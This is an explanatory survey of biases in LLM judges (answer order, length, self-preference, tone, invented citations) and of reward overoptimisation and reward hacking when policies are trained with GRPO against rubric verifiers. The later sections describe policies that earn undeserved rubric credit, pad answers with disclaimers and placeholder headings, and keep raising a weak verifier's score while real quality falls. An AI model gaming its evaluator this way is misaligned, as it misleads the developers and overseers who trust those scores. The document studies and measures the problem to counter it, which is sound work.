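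Selecting texts by the judge's verdict has the same effect, even if the model stays the same. If the developer draws several answers to each prompt and releases one that the judge passes, the judge's approval rate for released answers is 100%. In the sample of 200, people passed 134 of the 152 answers that the judge passed, so they would pass about 88% of the released ones. The old correction would give 94%. Training against the judge can widen the gap further through reward hacking, since the policy may learn to write kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the rated sample.

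The developer can address this by collecting ratings on the new texts. Another 200 ratings at the Rwandan fee would cost about $1,800, so checking a training run at ten points would cost about $18,000, far less than the $4.6 million for rating every answer in the illustrative run. But such a check corrects only the average score, and a correction that shifts all the scores in a group equally has no effect on GRPO.

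## Experiments that change one feature of the text or the setting

A controlled experiment can show what influences an evaluator's verdicts. New human ratings don't show this, though they can correct the evaluator's average score. In the experiment, the researcher alters one feature of a text that should have nothing to do with its quality and checks whether the verdict changes. The feature may be the text's place in the prompt, its length, its claimed author, a citation or its tone.

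An experiment that changes one feature of the text or setting can reveal biases that an agreement study misses because the human raters share them. If an evaluator favours an answer more after someone pads it with empty phrases, better content can't be the reason. The experiment needs no human ratings, because it compares the evaluator's verdicts before and after the change. It doesn't show whether the original verdict was right, and it only works if the change doesn't affect quality. That is easier to ensure when swapping the order of two answers than when changing their tone.

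A judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every unedited prompt twice and calculated an excess:

$$E = \text{share of verdicts changed by the edit} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and an edit on its own would change 20. If the two act independently, chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so the researcher sees 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves 16, which slightly underestimates the edit's true effect of 20.

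The result also depends on which answer is edited. A judge that marks down answers with citations will look more accurate if the experimenter adds a citation only to the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in typed decision models, a cheap new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. The median model picked the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and 41% when the better answer had one.

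### The order of two answers

Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. They defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also had 17 of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means that the judge gave the same verdict every time.

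| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
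| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges and also the most biased. A judge can be both, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen when the order of the answers was swapped, but it had little position bias and the lowest repeatability, so many of its changes were probably noise.

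The sizes of these biases are less certain than the ranking. If a judge never calls a tie and picks the same response in both orders, that response wins once when shown first and once when shown second. Position bias therefore can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped. Five of the seven judges in the table exceed that limit. Ties or the way the study coded its verdicts may explain this.

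Llama 3.3 became far more sensitive to order on JudgeBench, whose problems it often can't solve. Judges may rely on the order of the answers when they can't tell which is better. The results for the typed decision models fit this explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found that, excluding edits to tone and citations in the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed after an edit, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

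The newest LLM judges have almost lost this bias. In the same study, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five LLM judges from 2026. The eight typed decision models ranged from 8 to 24. Developers built two of them, which scored 8 and 14, from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 6 as an ordinary judge. Switching to a typed decision model to save money (the typical LLM judge cost 37 times as much) may therefore bring the bias back.

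### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to ask the evaluator twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to call a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls, so judging every pair in the illustrative training run would take about 3.5 million instead of 1.75 million.

The ties are a second cost, and with a weak judge they can be the larger one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open-weights models released in 2024 and found that 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order changed. Random error alone wouldn't do this. If a judge has a steady preference and picks its favourite with probability $p$ each time, the two orders conflict with probability

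$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than one half. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, they conflict with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The judge from Google's Gemma 2 family reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the two texts swapped places. If it followed position alone, this rate means it chose its preferred position with probability $q \approx 0.88$. Judging each pair in both orders and counting reversals as ties keeps this bias from favouring either text, but it turns most of the judge's verdicts into ties and discards any information they held about which text was better.

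When a judge returns probabilities, averaging them over the two orders keeps more information. For the typed decision models, this averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Scoring each text in its own prompt avoids the order problem but loses the advantages of direct comparison.

### A length bias that may have vanished

Norman and colleagues also correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict, using both answer orders. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.0103. They conclude that length bias is a much smaller concern than it was in 2023, at least for the one prompt they used.

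Correlations this close to zero between answer length and the judges' verdicts are hard to believe as they stand. These judges match human raters on roughly four out of five untied pairs, so they should share much of any preference those raters have for longer answers. Even an unbiased judge would show a correlation if the better answers in the set tended to be longer, because the measure doesn't control for quality. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce values around 0.02 in either direction if the true correlation were zero, yet all 21 judges had correlations within about 0.01 of zero. Their verdicts overlap, so these aren't 21 independent results, but values this uniformly small may mean that something cancelled out.

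The way the verdicts are coded could cause this. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y, and the judge prefers X whichever answer comes first.

| Order | Length of first answer minus second | Winner by place | Winner by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | +100 | First | X |
| Y, then X | −100 | Second | X |

If the program records the winner by position, both rows link length with winning, but if it records the winner by name and the length difference by position, the rows cancel. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders would then get a correlation near zero, however strongly it favored long answers. The paper doesn't specify how the program coded verdicts after a swap. The planned release of the full data would let others check, and until then the result is weak evidence that length bias has gone.

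Contreras (2026) reports a much larger figure in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Three LLM judges and 151 people rated how verbose the models' answers were. Across the 25 models, average word count had a correlation of 0.87 with the judges' average ratings and 0.44 with the people's ratings.

This doesn't measure preference, because a judge that labels an answer verbose doesn't necessarily prefer it and may score it lower for being verbose. The gap between judges and people is also smaller than it looks. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and their average ratings for each model had a reliability of 0.31, which limits any correlation with them to about $\sqrt{0.31} = 0.56$. Dividing 0.44 by that limit gives 0.79, not far from the judges' figure.

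The padding experiments by Lukassen and colleagues test preference directly and suggest that the latest LLM judges penalise empty words. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five judges from 2026, while padding the worse answer changed at most 3. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The padding instructions asked for redundant phrases and no new information. Judges may therefore still favour length that comes with more content, as OpRaise's models did when they gave longer essays slightly higher marks.

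### Length-controlled scoring

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a fixed baseline model's, has used a statistical correction for length since 2024. In simplified form, it fits this model to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{new model wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $b$ is the effect of length on the judge, and $a$ is the new model's remaining advantage. After estimating $a$ and $b$, the program sets $d$ to zero and calculates the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's.

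Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons when its answers are one unit longer than the baseline's ($d = 1$), and $b$ is 0.5. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are $a + b\,d = 0.405$, so $a$ is −0.095. With no length difference ($d = 0$), the corrected win rate is about 48%, so the model's apparent lead came from its longer answers.

The length correction reduces how much a model can gain in a ranking by writing more. But the formula treats a redundant paragraph and a useful warning the same way, so a model that wins by including more relevant facts may lose credit for them. The correction also doesn't remove preferences for formatting or tone that are unrelated to length.

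### Judges and their relatives

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that rates its own answers highly may be right. Awuni and colleagues studied a related problem, a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Judges from four model families compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. An answer earned one point if it won in both orders, and each answer earned half a point if the two orders gave conflicting results.

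A better way to test whether a judge favors its own model family is to hold the candidate fixed and change the judge. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can confuse bias with answer quality. Qwen looks heavily biased by that measure, but it also wrote the strongest answers.

| Family being judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Corrected preference | Obvious measure |
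|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

(Llama's figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) The correction halves Qwen's apparent bias and reveals one in Yi that its weak answers had masked. All four preferences are positive, averaging 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). The effect remained after controlling for length and for quality, including with human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. But the two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of items, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

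Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, they gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a third factor could lead a judge both to predict a text well and to rate it highly.

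In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the models' own wording out of the experiment by using ready-made sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 such sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

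The average self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge. This excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores; including them, the average was 0.18. A more flexible analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, though judges varied a good deal. Some could still favour their own work and others undervalue it, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

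The researchers next told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". They used selections that the judge had scored about equally when it didn't know the source. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of its real source. The difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges both raised the selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's.

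Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on full research proposals, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. The label "your own" raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. The finding matters most when a model reviews its own draft and the prompt identifies it as such. Hiding the author's name would remove this cue but would leave any recognisable style in the text.

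One study found a preference without labels and the other didn't, but only the first could have shown a preference for familiar wording. Its judges read text worded by related models, while the judges in the second read sentences that none of the models had written. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart, so the results don't establish whether current judges still have such a preference for ordinary prose.

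### Tone, citations and other people's opinions

Lukassen and colleagues took most of their edits from CALM, a collection of tests for biased judges. The table gives the excess for some of these edits, in verdicts per 100.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
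| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Name a famous model as author of the worse answer and a weak one as author of the better | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Attach a social identity to one of the assistants | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |

The identity notes, which covered groups such as women and refugees, changed about as many verdicts as a neutral note saying "software engineer", so the effect seems to come from adding a note at all. The experiment tested only an artificial label, so names or dialect in real text could still affect a judge.

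The large effects of tone and citations are harder to interpret. In the tone test, both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity. An angry or fearful rewrite can make an answer less clear, so a changed verdict may be justified. Some of the invented citations were implausible, and it may be reasonable to count them against an answer. Human verdicts on the edited answers would help separate bias from justified changes, but the study didn't collect any.

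In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added favourable and unfavourable cues to answers that seven judges scored from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for the other judges. Favourable cues had a much smaller effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, and a note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised the score by about 0.8 points.

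They then looked inside three open-weights judges. Each layer of a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers compared these states with and without a cue, mainly in cases where the cue had moved the score, to find the direction $v$ in which it pushed them. During a new judgment, they could then change the state $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

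Adding the direction to the judge's state for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the state for an answer with the cue brought the score back near its original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction can control the bias, though the cue may also affect the score in other ways.

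The directions also helped to predict when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least a point. On three benchmarks that the predictor hadn't trained on, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random case with such a drop above a random case without one) was 0.82. A language model that read only the text got 0.63, and guessing gives 0.5. A developer might use these predictions to flag doubtful verdicts, but would need access to the judge's internal states, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

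### How far the remedies reach

Swapping the order of the two answers addresses only position bias. If a judge marks down answers for containing a citation, it will usually do so in both positions, and the two verdicts will agree.

Averaging a panel's scores reduces biases that differ between judges. If the judges' individual errors about some feature are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging nine judges reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, but an error of 0.5 points that they all share stays at 0.5.

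A panel with one judge from each candidate's family largely offsets judges' preference for their own family, because each judge favours a different candidate. A candidate from a family with no judge on the panel doesn't benefit from this preference. When Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons.

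A panel of judges would help little with tone, invented citations and padding, because the added judges would mostly react the same way. All five of the 2026 LLM judges reacted to each of these features, usually on the same prompts as the typed decision models. Similarly, in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, majority votes among five judges did no better than the best single judge.

Written instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Every prompt in the study by Lukassen and colleagues told the judge to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, yet order still affected the typed decision models and padding still affected the LLM judges. The study didn't test any judge without these instructions, so it can't show how much they helped. Xu and colleagues found that telling judges to be strict lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 but did not change the asymmetry between good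 and bad cues.

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that verdicts given 80% are right 80% of the time. Among the typed decision models, those with better calibration were not less biased. Evaluators can still use the probabilities to send close calls to a second judge, which catches many verdicts that a small cue could change. But emotional tone, and citations in better answers, also changed confident verdicts.

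The other meaning is correcting scores with a sample of human ratings, as prediction-powered inference does. Unlike a panel, this can remove an average error that all judges share, provided people don't share it. In a possible example from Contreras, models that described themselves as more responsive, meaning adaptable and engaged, also got higher responsiveness ratings from LLM judges (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.18. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the link with the judges' ratings. The difference between the correlations is based on 25 models and one test that only just reached significance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

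## Experiments that train a model against an evaluator

In the bias experiments, researchers chose which features of a text to change. A policy trained against an evaluator tries many answers and shifts towards those that score highly, so it can pick up features that nobody thought to test, including some too rare to show up in an agreement study.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a quirk that makes an evaluator give a worthless text its top score. If researchers compare the evaluator with people on 500 ordinary answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them has the quirk, and one that did would lower raw agreement by only 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it selects an answer with the quirk whenever one turns up. With eight answers per prompt, one turns up on 0.8% of prompts, and with a thousand, on 63%. Reinforcement learning needs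 fewer answers per prompt. With 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each, the quirk appears about once every two steps on average. GRPO then makes the answer containing it more likely, so the quirk appears more often in later steps.

Underrating a good answer does less damage than overrating a bad one, because the policy moves away from the underrated answer but can still find other good ones. Optimisation therefore favours answers that the evaluator overrates. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

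### Where quality peaks

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained policies against it, allowing some to move further from the starting model than others. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation. With more, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less and eventually judged them worse than the starting model's.

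Every point on such a curve requires new human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its "gold" scores as real quality. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. They could compute the gold score of any answer.

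They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \text{ over the answers } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ writes}$$

It is 0 for an unchanged model. For best-of-n sampling it is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows very slowly with $n$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the following formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the starting model:

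$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the proxy's errors take the improvement back. Both numbers depend on the proxy and on the method. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$a - 2b\,d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

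and for reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

After peaking at distance $d^*$, the gain falls back to zero at $2d^*$ for best-of-n and at $ed^* \approx 2.7d^*$ for reinforcement learning.

The next table applies the best-of-n formula to two invented reward models, both with $a = 0.6$.

| Answers per prompt ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Gain with $b = 0.12$ | Gain with $b = 0.20$ |
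|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

With eight answers per prompt, the two reward models look fairly similar. With 1,400, one is at its peak and the other has lost almost half of its best gain. A developer who draws only a few answers may not notice the difference, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than such a small sample does. If $a/b$ is 3, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. Best-of-n sampling would need around $10^{24}$ answers per prompt to move that far.

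Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

A developer can't use the formulas to choose a stopping point in advance, because estimating $a$ and $b$ requires gold scores, which real projects lack. The experiment also leaves out the raters' own mistakes and covers only a proxy's failure to copy its raters, because the gold model is right by definition.

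### Weak and strong verifiers

A rubric might be harder to exploit than a single learned score, because the policy has to satisfy many explicit criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scale AI, tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weights chat model from 2024, on medical and science questions. For each subject, the researchers trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier (the paper's term for the model that applies the rubrics in training) and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker verifier. It agreed with the paper's panel of three frontier models less often than GPT-OSS-120B did on medical criteria, and the gap was wider in science, where GPT-4o-mini agreed 76% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%.

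The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts were not used in training. At regular checkpoints, the panel scored the same answers as the verifier using the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores had to come from how they applied the criteria.

To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, those that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits that the whole panel rejects:

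$$E = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the new credits are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, $E$ is 40%. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, which keeps the rate low.

| Verifier in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
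|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A starting rate of 39% is plausible even though the verifier wrongly credits only about 10% of medical criteria, because the untrained model met only about 29% of its rubrics by weight. When most criteria aren't met, false positives can make up a large part of the reward even if they are a small share of all criteria. For example, if the verifier missed 7 of the 29 points the model earned and wrongly added 10, then 10 of the 32 points it awarded were undeserved, nearly a third.

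Training with the weak verifier still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score continued to rise. HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and a different grader, showed a similar rise and fall. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper puts the loss at a quarter, which doesn't match its own scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

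Using a larger policy didn't prevent exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. These models reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved point

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Language models described what went wrong in each case and sorted the descriptions into three types. These examples, again about a child's fever, are invented.

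| Type | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Names dehydration as a risk and explains how to recognise it | "Watch out for dehydration." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | States that children should not take aspirin | "Use a children's paracetamol syrup." |
| Right topic, wrong or vaguer claim | 29.4% | States that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor the same day | "Fever in young babies can be serious." |

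Each of the three answers covers the right subject and contains nothing false, but leaves out the part that would help a parent. A verifier that accepts such answers rewards a policy for mentioning many subjects briefly.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric verification in general. They may be right, but the categories are broad enough that verifiers with different weaknesses could produce similar proportions.

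### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A perfect verifier would still leave the rubric's own omissions. To look for their effects, the researchers compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 prompts. When panel members judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

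| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Under 9% rewards it for being correct throughout or for leaving something out. After training, answers met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

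But the judges' instructions may exaggerate the decline. The prompt without the rubric told them to base the score for factual correctness on the number of false claims, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. This seems to explain part of the decline. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the "contains" criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria they met. A patient might accept some extra length in return for more complete advice. Doctors' ratings would help to settle whether the trained policy's answers are worse, but the study has none for these answers.

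The same policy also looks less damaged on HealthBench prompts, where its answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length. Judges without the rubric lowered their overall rating by 0.24 points on these prompts, compared with 1.02 on the others. But the rising HealthBench score doesn't refute the criticism, because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for including particular content.

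### What the panel can establish

The panel is a stronger reference than GPT-4o-mini, but it can be wrong. The researchers used macro-F1 to compare every model's verdicts with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored in the same range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When GPT-OSS-120B credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, the experts might agree with either, so some of the 15–21% exploitation under the strong verifier may come from panel errors.

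The rise under the weak verifier is harder to attribute to an overly strict panel, which would have been too strict from the start. Yet GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 on the same test, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B. From those scores, a developer would hardly expect it to give seven times as many undeserved credits in training. The texts in that test came from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against either verifier.

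The researchers ran each configuration once, so they can't tell how much the curves would vary between runs. The largest policy had 32 billion parameters, and a more capable one might learn to meet the criteria properly or find subtler ways to avoid doing so.

### Knowing when to stop

If real quality peaks during training, a developer can keep the checkpoint at the peak. A weak verifier's score doesn't show where the peak is, because the score keeps rising afterward. A panel of frontier models can identify the peak, but it is expensive to run at every checkpoint.

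*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how probable each of these answers is for the same policy with and without the rubric, and averages the difference over tokens:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\log p_{\text{without rubric}} - \log p_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

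If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the policy writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. Answers written with the rubric are a good target by the panel's standard. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it saw the rubric, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-verifier run achieved without it.

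Over the four main runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. In medical runs with the weak verifier at three policy sizes, stopping where $\Delta$ peaked lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, while stopping where the verifier's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81. $\Delta$ was therefore the better guide to when to stop, but training too long did little harm in these runs.

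$\Delta$ can't detect a bad rubric. Under the strong verifier, it kept improving until the end of training, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Training too long did much more damage in *Rubric Dropout*. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. In science, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

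The remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, and draw a new selection at each step. All answers in a group are scored on the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose one answer leads its group by six points because it meets one six-point criterion, and another leads by six because it meets six one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average three points. But the first lead is always either six or zero, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded less reliably than a generally better answer. The researchers offer this as a motivation, not a proven mechanism.

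These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, in per cent:

| | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the science domain, a developer who trained on the full rubric and kept the best checkpoint would have a policy that scores ten points higher than the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

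The medical gains may also be due to chance. The largest came with a 4-billion-parameter policy, where 50% dropout raised the late average from 23.2 with the full rubric to 26.2. The researchers repeated only a few settings, including this one, and the second run got 23.1. The science gains are more convincing because dropout helped at all three policy sizes and both dropout rates.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric would still reward the same trick. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical setting, where the earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points. POW3R, the method that shifts weight towards criteria on which a group's answers differ, scored 1.2 points below the plain rubric. This weighting may put more pressure on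 the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit, but a single run with such a small difference can't establish that.

### Checking what a program can check

For criteria that don't need a judge's opinion, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a language model to extract a value from the answer and a program to compare it with the correct one. If a criterion were about a medicine's dose, the model would copy out "250 mg" and the program would check the number. The model isn't shown the correct value, because it might then report that value even if the answer didn't contain it. Other criteria still go to an LLM judge.

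The researchers tested the evaluator on 1,000 faulty answers designed to fool it. Without the program, the evaluator wrongly credited 21.2% of criteria on adversarial answers and 15.1% on answers that never stated a final result. With the program, those rates fell to 18.0% and 11.5%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% with or without the program, so an agreement study on those answers would not have shown its benefit.

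A reduction of three or four points still leaves many ways to exploit the evaluator, and the test used fixed answers rather than a model training against the evaluator. The tasks also suited the method, because they were questions about images and the program could check 61% of the criteria in the evaluator's training data. The program would be able to check much less in an essay or a piece of medical advice.

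### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

Researchers who study hacking in ordinary training runs have to infer both its cause and when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the cause themselves. Their reward adds a bonus to a judge's normal score $J$:

$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the total, while the researchers can follow both parts.

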